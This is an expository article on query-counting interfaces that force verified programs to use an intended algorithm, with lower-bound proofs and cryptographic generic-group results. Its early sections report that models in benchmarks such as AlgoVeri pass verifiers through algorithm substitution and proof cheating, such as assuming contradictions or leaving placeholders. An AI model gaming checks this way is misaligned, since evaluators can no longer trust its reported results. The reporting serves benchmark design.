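# Query-counting interfaces that restrict which algorithm a program can use

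## What is algorithm substitution, and what is a query-counting interface?

Formal verification means using a computer to prove that a program meets a mathematical description, called the *specification*. The specification lists what the program may assume about its input (the preconditions) and what must be true of its output (the postconditions). The *implementation* is the code that runs. A *machine-checkable proof* is an argument detailed enough for a checking program to confirm that the implementation meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

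Work on AI-written verified code often uses three systems, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both leave the logical work to an automatic solver but need hints from the programmer, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. Lean is a proof assistant. The author builds the proof step by step, and a small trusted core checks it. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

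### What a specification leaves open

The usual specification of sorting has two conditions on the output list: each element is no larger than the one after it, and the list is a rearrangement of the input. Bubble sort meets them by passing through the list and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass makes no swap. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. Given [3, 1, 2], both return [1, 2, 3]. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the list's length for bubble sort and far more slowly for merge sort, but neither condition limits that number.

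No specification that concerns only inputs and outputs can exclude bubble sort while allowing merge sort. A list of integers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so any two correct sorting programs agree on every input. In Lean, two functions that agree on every input are equal (function extensionality), so whatever is true of one is true of the other. Any added postcondition that excludes bubble sort therefore also excludes merge sort.

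*Algorithm substitution* is meeting a formal specification with an easier algorithm than the one the task's author wanted to elicit, which is called the *reference algorithm*. The substituted program is still correct. A verified bubble sort, for example, does sort, and it is fast enough for ten items. But it is too slow to be useful for a hundred million records, and if a model submits it to a benchmark meant to measure whether the model can verify merge sort, the benchmark has measured something else.

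Models have an incentive to substitute algorithms mostly because proofs are hard to produce. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with Verus. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, produced correct code from an English description 97.51% of the time and a valid proof 13.82% of the time. It completed the specification, code and proof together on 6.76% of the problems. When proofs are so much harder to produce than code, a model gains by choosing whichever algorithm has the shortest proof. The usual procedure allows this. Bursuc and colleagues, for example, let the model rewrite its implementation between attempts to make the proof easier. They define a program's documentation as a description of the intended behaviour that sometimes prescribes an algorithm, and its specification as the intended behaviour written in formal language. The proof checker can't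 enforce the prescribed algorithm because it appears only in the English documentation.

### Substitution in AlgoVeri

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark where substitution is visible in the scores. It has 77 classical algorithms, including red-black trees, Bellman-Ford shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Each has an English description and matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model being tested writes code and a proof, and can use the verifier's error messages to revise them for up to 15 rounds (eight for GPT-5.3 Codex).

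Their maximum-flow task specifies the result but not the algorithm. The problem is to find how much can pass through a network from one point to another when every link has a capacity. The postcondition requires that some valid flow have the returned value and that no valid flow have a larger one. The reference algorithm, Edmonds-Karp, is named in a comment inside the blank where the code should go, but any other correct method would also verify. The contract for linear search through a sorted list is, if anything, looser. It requires the returned position to be where the elements stop being smaller than a target, so binary search would satisfy it too.

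Because the verifier cannot tell such programs apart, Zhao and colleagues added a second check, in which a language model judges whether the verified program matches the English description. In Dafny, 43 of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions to the 77 tasks passed the verifier (55.84%), and 31 also passed the judge (40.26%). GPT-5.3 Codex's total in Lean fell by half, from 18 programs (23.38%) to nine (11.69%). Some open-weight models lost nearly half even with ten attempts at the benchmark. Devstral-2 fell from 33.77% to 18.18% in Dafny, and GPT-OSS-120B from 25.97% to 14.29% in Lean. But Qwen3-235B lost nothing in Lean, and no model lost more than two programs in Verus.

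One of the rejected patterns is a union-find structure without path compression. Union-find tracks which items belong to the same group. Every item points to a parent, and a program finds an item's group by following the pointers up to the root. Path compression redirects each item passed on the way straight to the root, so that the next search is short. A program without it gives the same answers more slowly, but its author doesn't have to prove that the redirected pointers still describe the same groups.

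Algorithm substitution does not explain all twelve lost programs. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the falls to cheating on the proof. A model may insert an instruction to assume a contradiction, from which everything follows, or leave in Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The judge is instructed to check for these tricks, the wrong choice of algorithm, and calls to ready-made library routines, and to give a single yes or no, so the percentages don't show how much each cause contributed. The difference matters because proof cheating often leaves marks in the text. Bursuc and colleagues check for known bypass patterns automatically before they run the verifier, but a keyword check would not catch a substitution such as a union-find without path compression.

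The filter also provides only a model's judgement. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a sanity check and leave the primary decision to the verifier, which seems right, because whether a program uses a given algorithm has no sharp answer. For example, many practical merge sorts switch to a simpler method on short stretches of the list, and readers will disagree about whether that is still merge sort. The verdict therefore depends on the reader, even though the proof was meant to remove the need for trust.

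*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three conditions that people conflate when they call AI-written code verified: the verifier accepts the code, the proof is tied to the external specification, and that specification captures the intended meaning. A program that substitutes bubble sort for merge sort meets the first two. It fails the third only if the intended meaning included the choice of algorithm, which an input-output specification cannot express.

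Writing an algorithm into the specification does not force a program to use it. A specification that defines the right answer as "whatever merge sort returns" still accepts bubble sort, because the two return the same thing. Most benchmark authors avoid the practice for another reason, which Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) give in *CLEVER*. If the specification of the Fibonacci numbers contains the rule for computing them, a model can copy the rule into its program and prove the two equal by unfolding definitions. GPT-4o did much the same on a task about palindromes, copying the condition from the specification into the code. Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote all 161 of their specifications to reveal nothing about the implementation, which prevents this copying but still allows a program to substitute one algorithm for another.

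### Taking the data away

The alternative is to leave the specification of the answer unchanged and restrict the program's access to the data. A program that must sort a list, for example, is given only the number of items. It can send queries of the form "is item *i* smaller than item *j*?" to another program, which holds the items, answers the queries, and counts them. If the query limit is high enough for merge sort but too low for bubble sort, bubble sort reaches the limit before it finishes sorting.

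Programming contests have used this arrangement for years. In a Codeforces guide for contestants, MikeMirzayanov describes the *interactor*, a program that the jury writes and connects to the contestant's program so that the output of each becomes the input of the other. The definitions below follow *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of contest problems that use an interactor.

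The *solver* $S$ is the program under test. The interactor $J$ holds the hidden input $x$. The *interface* is the set of operations through which the solver may learn about $x$; theorists call it an oracle. One counted use of an operation is a *query*. A protocol $\Pi$ fixes the format of the messages, the way a run ends, and what counts as a query, and the *budget* $B$ is the largest number of queries the solver may make on one input. The *transcript* $\tau$ is the full record of queries and replies. It starts as $\tau_0$, which holds whatever is public from the outset, such as the length of the list. In round $t$ the following happens:

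$$q_t = S_{\text{qry}}(\tau_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = J(x, \tau_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} \circ (q_t, r_t).$$

In each round, the solver computes its next query $q_t$ from the transcript so far, the interactor computes the reply $r_t$, and the pair is appended to the transcript. After the last round, the solver computes its answer $a = S_{\text{out}}(\tau)$ from the complete transcript $\tau$. The judge accepts the run if and only if the transcript conforms to the protocol and contains at most $B$ queries, and $a$ is correct for $x$.

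The interactor takes the hidden input $x$ as an argument and the solver does not, so the solver can learn about $x$ beyond the public data only through the transcript, where its queries are counted. The transcript also gets around the obstacle of extensionality, because two sorting programs that are equal as functions from lists to lists usually produce different transcripts, and a specification can set conditions on a transcript. It cannot constrain steps that the transcript does not record.

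Because the interactor's line contains the earlier transcript as well as $x$, an interactor can choose the hidden data during the run instead of fixing them in advance. Such an *adaptive* interactor may choose whatever data make the task hardest, as long as every reply it has already given stays true.

### Finding the k-th zero

The contest problem *CF1520F1 Guess the K-th Zero (Easy version)*, as reproduced on Luogu, illustrates the rule. The interactor holds a row of up to 200,000 zeros and ones, and the solver must find the position of the *k*-th zero from the left using at most 20 queries. The only operation is a range sum, in which the solver names two positions and learns the number of ones between them, inclusive. Announcing the answer does not count as a query, and the interactor is not adaptive.

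If the solver could see the row, the easy algorithm would be to scan it and count zeros. The USACO Guide, a training site for contestants, explains the method the budget calls for, binary search. The solver asks for the sum of cells 1 to *m* and subtracts it from *m* to get the number of zeros up to *m*. If that number is at least *k*, the *k*-th zero is at *m* or to its left; otherwise it is to the right. Choosing *m* in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with each query.

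Suppose the row has 32 cells, *k* is 9 and the budget is five. The hidden row is

1101 0110 1101 0110 1001 0100 1011 1011

and the run goes as follows.

| Query | Cells summed | Reply | Zeros up to there | The ninth zero lies in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 10 | 6 | 17 to 32 |
| 2 | 1 to 24 | 13 | 11 | 17 to 24 |
| 3 | 1 to 20 | 12 | 8 | 21 to 24 |
| 4 | 1 to 22 | 13 | 9 | 21 to 22 |
| 5 | 1 to 21 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

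The solver outputs 21. The judge accepts because the solver's five queries were well formed and within the budget, and the ninth zero is in cell 21. A solver that checked the row one cell at a time would have needed 21 queries and exceeded the budget on the sixth.

A solver could also stop after the fourth query and guess. On this row, a guess of 21 is right, and the judge would accept the run because the rule concerns one run on one hidden input. But if cells 21 and 22 were swapped, the first four replies would be the same and the answer would be 22, so a solver that always guesses 21 at this point would fail. Contest judges therefore run a solver on many hidden inputs, or use an adaptive interactor that chooses the other row after receiving the guess. A formal proof would have to cover every *x*.

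At full size, binary search needs at most 18 queries for 200,000 cells, since 2 to the power of 18 is 262,144, while the walk can take close to 200,000. A budget of 20 queries therefore rules out the walk and leaves binary search two to spare, which a solver could use on any cells before it starts halving.

The same budget also excludes a reasonable algorithm. A solver that repeatedly cuts the remaining stretch into three equal parts, using two queries to find the right one, is logarithmic like binary search: its query count grows with the logarithm of the length. After 20 queries it has made ten cuts, and more than three positions remain, since 200,000 divided by 3 to the power of 10 is about 3.4. It needs 24 queries to finish. A budget of 30 would let it pass and still leave the walk with almost no chance.

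So on this task, the author loses nothing by setting a more generous limit. Not every task has such a wide gap between the query counts of its good algorithms and its easy ones. Can an author generally set a budget that excludes the easy algorithm but admits several good ones, or does a budget low enough to prevent substitution allow only one algorithm?

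## Which operations can the interface allow, and what does each choice rule out?

The choice of operations excludes some algorithms regardless of the query budget, because a solver cannot run an algorithm whose steps the interface does not offer. The operations also determine the difference in query count between the good and the easy algorithms, and therefore whether any budget could separate them.

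### One task, three interfaces

The easy algorithm for deciding whether a list of *n* items contains a duplicate is a double loop that compares every item with every other.

If the interface allows only the query "are items *i* and *j* equal?", a solver checking for duplicates must ask about all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs when the items all differ, because any pair it skips could be a match. That is 499,500 queries for a thousand items. No algorithm can use fewer queries than a double loop here, so any query limit that leaves the task solvable also allows the double loop. Sorting the items into groups of equal ones takes a similar number of queries in this case. According to *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025), a solver that chooses each query based on earlier replies needs on the order of *nk* queries for *k* groups, which becomes *n*² when no two items match.

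If the query is instead "is item *i* smaller than item *j*?", a solver can merge-sort the list and then check each item against its neighbour, since equal items end up side by side. For a thousand items, the sort takes at most 8,977 comparisons and checking neighbours takes another 999. The double loop still works, because two items are equal if neither is smaller than the other, but it may need two queries per pair. A budget of 20,000 queries rules out the double loop and leaves room for sorting methods that use more comparisons than merge sort.

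Finally, the query could be "what is item *i*?" A solver can then read each item once and store it in a hash table, which finds an earlier copy of a value almost immediately. But after a thousand reads, the solver has the whole list in its own memory and can run the double loop there without making another query.

| Query | Best method | Its queries for 1,000 items, at worst | The double loop's queries, at worst |
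|---|---|---|---|
| Are *i* and *j* equal? | Double loop | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| Is *i* smaller than *j*? | Sort, then check neighbours | 9,976 | 999,000 |
| What is *i*? | Read everything into a hash table | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only order comparisons let a query budget separate the double loop from a better algorithm. Equality tests reveal the least about the data and direct reads reveal the most, but a program can still substitute the double loop with either one. Making the interface as restrictive as possible therefore won't necessarily work.

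### What comparisons cannot reveal

A comparison interface also excludes some good algorithms. Counting sort keeps a tally for every possible value and uses each item's value as the index of the tally to increase. Radix sort distributes items by one digit at a time. Given [32, 17, 31], it orders them by last digit to get [31, 32, 17] and then by first digit to get [17, 31, 32]. Neither algorithm compares items, and both need to read a value or a digit, which a comparison doesn't return.

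Henglein (2008) showed in *What is a Sorting Function?* that a programmer can expose an order as an inequality test, a comparator or a stable sorting function (one that keeps equal items in their original sequence), and can build any of these from any other. A sorting function can use linear-time methods such as radix sort internally, whereas an inequality test rules them out. The difference is even larger under a query budget, because one call to a sorting function would finish a job that takes thousands of comparisons.

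The exclusion of counting and radix sort follows from a property called rank invariance. Let $\rho(i)$ be the number of items smaller than item $i$. If the items are all different, then

$$x_i < x_j \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \rho(i) < \rho(j).$$

Replacing the items in a list by their ranks, for example [40, 7, 1000] by [1, 0, 2], leaves every run of the solver unchanged. The first query is the same for both lists because the solver knows only the list's length at that point. The reply is also the same, so the second query is the same, and so on until the answer. If the solver flips coins, this holds when it gets the same flips in both runs. Counting sort, by contrast, needs tallies up to 1000 for the first list but only up to 2 for the second.

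Cremer (2026), in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*, states rank invariance for programs, formalised in Lean 4, that can only compare their inputs and pass them on. The theorems concern lists of distinct natural numbers, and rank invariance extends them to distinct items from any ordered set. It also makes testing easier, because an author can check a deterministic solver on every possible list of five different items by running it on only the 120 orderings of five ranks.

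If an interface allows only equality tests, relabelling the items leaves every run unchanged as long as equal items stay equal and different items stay different, so no solver can sort with these tests alone. Direct reads have no such invariance once the solver has read the whole list. To find out what a set of operations excludes, an author can look for two inputs that get the same reply to every query. An algorithm that must behave differently on those inputs cannot run.

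### The generic group model

Cryptographers have studied one such interface in particular depth. A *group* is a set with a reversible operation that combines any two elements into a third. A group is *cyclic* if repeatedly combining one element, the generator *g*, with itself produces all the others. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 under multiplication modulo 7 form a cyclic group with generator 3, whose successive powers are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The *discrete logarithm problem* is to find *x* given *g* and *g* to the power of *x*. In this group, the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3. Nobody knows a fast way to solve the problem in suitable large groups, and widely used cryptographic protocols depend on that.

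In *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems*, Shoup (1997) analysed solvers that receive group elements only as opaque labels. The interactor holds *x* and a function $\sigma$ that assigns a different bit string to each exponent from 0 to *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of elements. The solver starts with $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(x)$, the labels of the generator and the target. In each query it picks two labels it already has and receives the label for the sum or difference of their exponents. Because each element has exactly one label, the solver can check whether two elements are equal by comparing their labels, without a query. An algorithm that needs only these queries and comparisons is *generic* and runs in any group.

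Let *p* be the largest prime that divides *n*. Shoup proved that when *x* and the labels are random, a solver that makes *m* queries finds *x* with a probability of at most the order of *m*²/*p*. Reliable success therefore takes on the order of √*p* queries. The argument is short. Every label the solver obtains stands for an exponent $ax + b$, where the solver knows *a* and *b*. It learns something useful about *x* only when two different expressions turn out to be equal, and any given pair is equal for at most one value of *x* in *p*. Among *k* labels there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so

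$$\Pr[\text{some pair coincides}] \;\le\; \frac{k(k-1)}{2p}.$$

If *p* is near 2^256, a solver with 2^100 labels still has less than one chance in 2^56 of succeeding.

Two different algorithms come close to this bound when *n* is prime. *Abstract Models of Computation in Cryptography* (Maurer, 2005) describes *baby-step giant-step*, in which the solver computes the labels of known exponents at regular intervals, then adds 1 to the unknown exponent *x* repeatedly until its label matches one of them. Suppose *n* is 101 and *x* is 37. The solver computes the labels of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, then those of *x*, *x* + 1, *x* + 2 and *x* + 3. The label of *x* + 3 matches that of 40, so *x* is 37. This method takes at most about 20 labels, while trying every exponent could take 101. However, the solver has to store about √*n* labels.

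*Pollard's rho* needs almost no storage. It walks through the group, using the current label to choose the next step. For instance, it can divide the labels into three classes and apply a different operation for each. Because the label determines the step, a walk that returns to an earlier element enters a loop, which the solver can detect without storing the path. The two expressions for the repeated element then give an equation for *x*. The walk takes on the order of √*p* steps, though Shoup notes that this assumes the labels behave like random ones.

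So an interface can have a proven minimum number of queries and still allow more than one algorithm. Both methods work by producing a collision between two expressions for the same element, which the interface requires. They differ in how they find the collision and how much memory they need.

Small changes to the allowed operations can raise or lower the bound, or rule out one of the algorithms. Shoup's interface doesn't count equality tests as queries. If each test does count and the solver cannot put the elements in order, it needs on the order of *n* queries, according to Maurer. As in the duplicate task, the solver then has to test elements pair by pair, so baby-step giant-step takes about *n* queries to find a match between two lists of about √*n* elements. Adding a test for whether one exponent is the product of two others lowers the proven minimum from the square root to the cube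 root of *p*. Maurer left open whether any algorithm achieves this minimum.

Maurer's interface shows the solver no labels. The elements sit in numbered slots, and the solver learns only which slots hold equal values. Pollard's rho uses labels to choose its next step, so it can't do that here. Maurer proved that when *n* is prime, a solver that can hold only a fixed number of elements needs on the order of *n* operations under this interface. Many papers treat this interface and the labelled one as the same. Zhandry's *To Label, or Not To Label (in Generic Groups)* showed that several textbook cryptographic constructions work with labels and are impossible without them. It also formalised a version in which a type system enforces the restriction.

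### A bound on the interface, not on the problem

*Index calculus* is much faster than √*p* in some groups, and neither interface permits it. It works, for example, when the elements are whole numbers modulo a large prime *q*, because whole numbers have prime factors. The solver raises *g* to random powers and keeps those results that split entirely into small primes. If *g* to the power of *r* comes out as 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, then *r* equals twice the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 3 (up to a multiple of *q* − 1). With enough equations of this kind the solver can work out the logarithms of all the small primes. It then multiplies the target by random powers of *g* until the result also splits into small primes, and reads off *x*. The running time is about

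$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\sqrt{\log q\,\log\log q}\right)\right),$$

which grows far more slowly than √*q*.

Index calculus cannot run on opaque labels because they have no prime factors. Shoup says his results "have no bearing on such algorithms". Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu (2026) write in *The Structured Generic-Group Model* that a generic bound should be read as showing that "any fast algorithm must be non-generic", which is a weaker claim than that no fast algorithm exists. The bound matches the best known attacks on many standard elliptic curves, but not for whole numbers modulo a prime, where index calculus is faster. Zhandry constructs an encryption scheme that is secure under both generic interfaces but insecure in every actual group.

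Cryptographers worry about this gap because a real attacker can inspect the representation. An interface author who wants to prevent a solver from substituting another algorithm creates the gap deliberately by hiding the representation. But a query budget derived from the √*p* bound is reliable only if the labels are opaque, because a solver that recognises the ordinary numbers behind them can use index calculus.

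Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues also measured how much of the representation an interface can reveal before the bound weakens. Their solver has Shoup's operations and, free of charge, a partial multiplication table for the labels. If the table involves a fraction $\delta$ of the labels, and the group has prime order *q*, the discrete logarithm still takes at least on the order of

$$\min\left(\sqrt{q},\; 1/\delta\right)$$

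queries. With *q* near 2 to the power of 256, a table that involves one label in 2 to the power of 128 leaves the order of the bound unchanged. A table that involves one label in 2 to the power of 40 lowers the guarantee to about 2 to the power of 40 queries, and for some tables an algorithm does reach the lower figure.

### Sorting from counterexamples

A query can also be a guess at the whole answer. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a solver that proposes a complete ranking of *n* items. The interactor either confirms the ranking or returns two items that the ranking puts in the wrong order. Merge sort can't run as written, because it has to choose which two items to compare, and here the interactor chooses the pair.

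Up to *k* of the returned pairs may be false, meaning that the ranking had them in the right order after all. The solver does not know *k*. Alon and colleagues proved that the smallest number of queries that always suffices is, up to a constant factor,

$$n \log n + nk.$$

When every reply is true, *k* is zero and the number of queries has the same order as in ordinary sorting. Even then, if the solver proposes an arbitrary ranking that fits the replies so far, an adversarial interactor may be able to prolong the run until it has covered all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

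The solver of Alon and colleagues chooses its proposals geometrically, treating each ranking as a region of an *n*-dimensional cube. The point (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), for example, puts item 2 first, then item 3, then item 1. All the rankings take up equal volumes, and each true counterexample cuts away the part of the cube on one side of a flat surface. The solver proposes the ranking at the centre of gravity of what remains. The next counterexample removes the side containing that centre, which by a theorem of Grünbaum holds at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the remaining volume. For a thousand items, the solver needs fewer than 13,000 rounds, against 499,500 for the worst careless solver. This bound covers only the number of rounds, and Alon and colleagues leave an efficient implementation to future work.

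False replies add many queries because each query must be a ranking. If the solver could instead submit a separate guess for every pair, it could take a weighted majority vote among the possible rankings and would need on the order of *n* log *n* + *k* queries. But the majority's guesses may contradict one another. Given the three rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, a majority puts *a* before *b*, *b* before *c* and *c* before *a*, and no ranking agrees with all three guesses.

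The interactor can use a cycle like this to make each permitted lie add about *n* rounds. It arranges all *n* items in a circle and treats each as coming before the next. Any ranking the solver proposes violates at least one link of the circle, and the interactor returns that link. The possible targets are the *n* rankings that follow the circle and break it at a single link. Each reply is true for all of these except the ranking that breaks at the named link, so the solver can discard that ranking only after the interactor has named the link *k* + 1 times. To be left with one candidate, the solver must discard *n* − 1 rankings, which takes at least (*n* − 1)(*k* + 1) rounds.

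## How is it proved that a task needs a given number of queries?

An author who sets a query budget needs to know the minimum number of queries needed to solve the task. If the budget is below that minimum, every solver fails, including the reference algorithm. A budget equal to the minimum is *tight*, and a larger one is *slack*. The author can show that a budget is large enough by finding one algorithm that solves the task within it. Showing that a budget is too small requires a *lower bound*, which is a proof that no algorithm, including those nobody has written yet, can solve the task within that budget.

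A proof that a task needs a given number of queries must cover every possible algorithm, so studying one is not enough. For example, the obvious way to find the second-largest of *n* items is to find the largest with *n* − 1 comparisons, set it aside, and find the largest of the rest with *n* − 2 more, for a total of 2*n* − 3. OpenDSA's *Adversarial Lower Bounds Proofs*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns against concluding that this is the minimum, since other algorithms need not work the same way. The largest item does not have to be compared with every other item, and for a thousand items a better method needs 1,008 comparisons instead of 1,997.

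### Counting the leaves of a decision tree

A solver that doesn't flip coins chooses each query based on the replies so far, so a single diagram, called a *decision tree*, can show all its possible runs. Each node is a query, each branch a reply and each leaf an answer. To sort *a*, *b* and *c*, for example, a solver can start by asking whether *a* is smaller than *b*. If it is, the solver asks whether *b* is smaller than *c*, and a second yes gives the order *a*, *b*, *c*. If the second reply is no, the solver still has to compare *a* with *c*. The other half of the tree is a mirror image. The tree has six leaves, two reached after two queries and four after three.

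The longest path from the top to a leaf is the number of queries in the worst case. A comparison of two different items has two possible replies, so a tree whose longest path has *d* queries has at most 2 to the power of *d* leaves. A sorting solver needs a separate leaf for each of the *n*! possible orders (*n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*), because each order calls for a different rearrangement. Therefore

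$$2^d \ge n!, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \ge \lceil \log_2(n!) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three items the bound is three comparisons, and for a thousand it is 8,530. No comparison sort can therefore improve on merge sort's worst case of 8,977 by more than 447.

The calculation changes when a query has more than two possible replies. In the task of finding the *k*-th zero, a range sum over 200,000 cells can take 200,001 values, so a single query could in principle lead to enough leaves for every position. Considering only some of the inputs gives a better bound. Suppose *k* is 1 and the row contains a single zero. Each range sum then has only two possible values, depending on whether the range includes the zero, but the zero can be in any of 200,000 cells. Seventeen queries are too few because they can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 17, or 131,072, cells. Binary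 search uses 18 queries, so it is optimal, and the contest allows more queries than necessary.

### What the replies have to prove

Leaf counting can give a bound far below the number of queries a task needs. The smallest of four items could be any of the four, so the tree needs at least four leaves. Two comparisons can produce four leaves, but no solver can find the smallest item with only two.

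Klappenecker, in *Adversarial Lower Bounds*, first observes that every item must take part in a comparison, since an item that never did could be smaller than all the others without affecting any reply. Each comparison involves two items, so this gives a bound of *n*/2, which for four items is again two. But every item except the minimum must also be the larger one in at least one comparison. Otherwise it could be lowered below all the others and every reply would stay true. Each comparison has only one larger item, so finding the minimum takes at least *n* − 1 comparisons, or three for four items. Scanning the list and keeping the smallest item so far takes exactly that many.

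A *certificate* is a set of queries and replies that is compatible with only one answer. When a correct solver answers, its transcript must contain a certificate. Otherwise, the transcript would also fit an input with a different answer.

A certificate for sorting must include a comparison of every pair of items that end up next to each other. Given [40, 7, 1000], a solver has to compare 7 with 40 and 40 with 1000. *Lower Bound Techniques in the Comparison-Query Model and Inversion Minimization on Trees* (Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan, 2024) explains that exchanging the ranks of two neighbours in the sorted order changes the reply to only the query that compares them, because every other item is below both or above both. A solver that skipped this query would rearrange the original list and the list with those ranks exchanged in the same way, and get one of them wrong.

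Bubble sort and merge sort make the same *n* − 1 comparisons on any given list of *n* distinct items, though their other comparisons may differ. The interface requires every solver to make these *n* − 1 comparisons, but does not determine when.

A certificate bound doesn't count the queries used to find the certificate. For sorting a thousand items, it is only 999 comparisons, far below 8,530. In the 32-cell example of the *k*-th zero, the sums up to cells 20 and 21 are enough to prove that the ninth zero is in cell 21, but the solver used three other queries to find out which sums it needed.

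### Playing against an adaptive interactor

An *adversary argument* can also account for the search. It uses an adaptive interactor, which theorists call an adversary, that follows a rule for keeping more than one answer possible for as long as it can. If every solver needs at least *m* queries against this rule, *m* is a lower bound, because some fixed input agrees with all the replies and a deterministic solver would make the same queries on it.

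For example, suppose a solver reads bits one at a time to find out whether a row of *n* bits contains a one, and the interactor always replies zero. Until the solver has read the whole row, an unread bit could still be a one, so *n* reads are necessary.

Finding the second-largest item needs a more elaborate rule. Say that an item *loses* a comparison when it is the smaller of the two. The interactor gives each item a weight of 1 and replies as follows:

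- If neither item has lost before, the heavier one wins and takes over the other's weight. Ties can go either way.
- If only one of them has lost before, the other wins and no weight moves.
- If both have lost before, any reply that fits the earlier ones will do.

Here is a run with eight items and a solver that holds a knockout tournament.

| Queries | Items compared | Weights | Winners | Winners' new weight |
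|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | *a*–*b*, *c*–*d*, *e*–*f*, *g*–*h* | 1 and 1 | *a*, *c*, *e*, *g* | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | *a*–*c*, *e*–*g* | 2 and 2 | *a*, *e* | 4 |
| 7 | *a*–*e* | 4 and 4 | *a* | 8 |
| 8 | *b*–*c* | 0 and 0 | *c* | 0 |
| 9 | *c*–*e* | 0 and 0 | *e* | 0 |

The first seven queries show that *a* is the largest. The second-largest must be an item that lost only to *a*, so it is *b*, *c* or *e*, and two more queries determine which.

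No solver can manage with fewer than nine. When the solver answers, only one item can be unbeaten, since with two unbeaten items either could be the largest and the other the second-largest. The unbeaten item therefore holds the entire weight, *n*. It started with 1, and each win at most doubled its weight, so it took part in at least log₂ *n* comparisons, rounded up. Each of the *n* − 2 items below the second-largest must also have lost to something other than the largest. Otherwise it could move up to second place without making any reply false. These losses require *n* − 2 further comparisons, because each comparison has one loser. The total is

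$$n - 2 + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil.$$

The tournament achieves this number for every *n*. Klappenecker's *Finding the Second Largest Element* gives a version of the proof in which the item known to exceed more items wins, even if it has already lost. That rule is too weak, because with four items a solver can get the interactor to reply that *a* is smaller than *b*, then that *c* and *d* are smaller than *a*. These three comparisons establish that *a* is second, although the bound is four. *Fragile Complexity of Comparison-Based Algorithms* (2019) includes the missing condition in a similar argument about the minimum, where an item that has never lost always beats one that has.

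The method works for equality tests as well as order comparisons. *Exact (n + 1) Comparison Complexity for the N-Repeated Element Problem* (2026) applies it to a list of 2*n* items in which one value appears *n* times and every other value once. Finding a repeated item takes at least *n* + 1 tests. With four items, for instance, two tests might show that item 1 differs from item 2 and item 3 from item 4. The repeated pair could still be items 1 and 3 or items 2 and 4, so the solver can't be sure that any particular item is repeated.

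An adaptive interactor can also establish the leaf-counting lower bound for sorting. It always gives the reply that leaves more orders possible, so each query eliminates at most half of the remaining orders. For a thousand items, the methods compare as follows.

| Task | Bound from counting answers | Bound from certificates | Bound from an adaptive interactor | A good solver's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
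| Sort | 8,530 | 999 | 8,530 | 8,977 (merge sort) |
| Find the smallest | 10 | 999 | 999 | 999 (single scan) |
| Find the second-largest | 10 | 999 | 1,008 | 1,008 (tournament) |

### Two lemmas for comparison tasks

The drawback of adversary arguments is that they need a new rule for each task. Hu and colleagues proved two lemmas that apply to any task whose answer depends only on the ranking of the items. Both are based on swapping two items with neighbouring ranks.

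The *sensitivity* of a task at a given ranking is the number of such exchanges that would change the correct answer. A solver must detect each of them with a separate comparison. There are only *n* − 1 pairs of neighbours, so this observation alone cannot give a bound above *n* − 1. The *Sensitivity Lemma* goes further by averaging over all rankings. If the average sensitivity is *s*, every decision tree for the task has at least

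$$\frac{\Gamma(s+2)}{n}$$

leaves, where Γ(*s* + 2) equals (*s* + 1)! when *s* is a whole number. The idea of the proof is that the more neighbouring pairs a transcript settles, the fewer rankings fit it, so a solver needs many different transcripts to cover them all. Sorting has the highest possible sensitivity, *n* − 1. For a thousand items the lemma gives a bound of 8,520 comparisons, ten fewer than the direct count.

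In the *Connectivity Lemma*, each ranking is a point, and two points are linked if their rankings have the same answer and differ only by swapping two adjacent items. Rankings that lead to the same leaf are always in the same cluster of linked points, because a series of swaps that the solver doesn't detect connects them. There are therefore at least as many leaves as clusters.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples is the task of deciding whether a list has an odd number of *inversions*, which are pairs of items in the wrong order. Counting the two possible answers gives a lower bound of only one query. But exchanging two neighbouring ranks always changes the number of inversions by exactly one, so no two points are linked and the tree needs *n*! leaves. The task therefore takes as many comparisons as sorting the list.

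Median finding has larger clusters. Two rankings belong to the same cluster only if they have the same median and the same items below it, so a solver that identifies the median by comparisons also learns which items are smaller and which are larger. Five items give 30 clusters and therefore a bound of five comparisons. Counting only the five possible answers gives a bound of three.

The Connectivity Lemma covers ordinary leaf counting and the known bounds for sorting, inversions and medians in one argument. Hu and colleagues developed both lemmas for a harder task from mathematical psychology, in which the solver may reorder the branches of a tree and must find the smallest number of inversions its leaves can have. There are only about *n*²/2 possible answers, so counting them gives a bound of about 2 log₂ *n*. For binary trees, the Sensitivity Lemma raises the bound to within order log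 *n* of the sorting bound.

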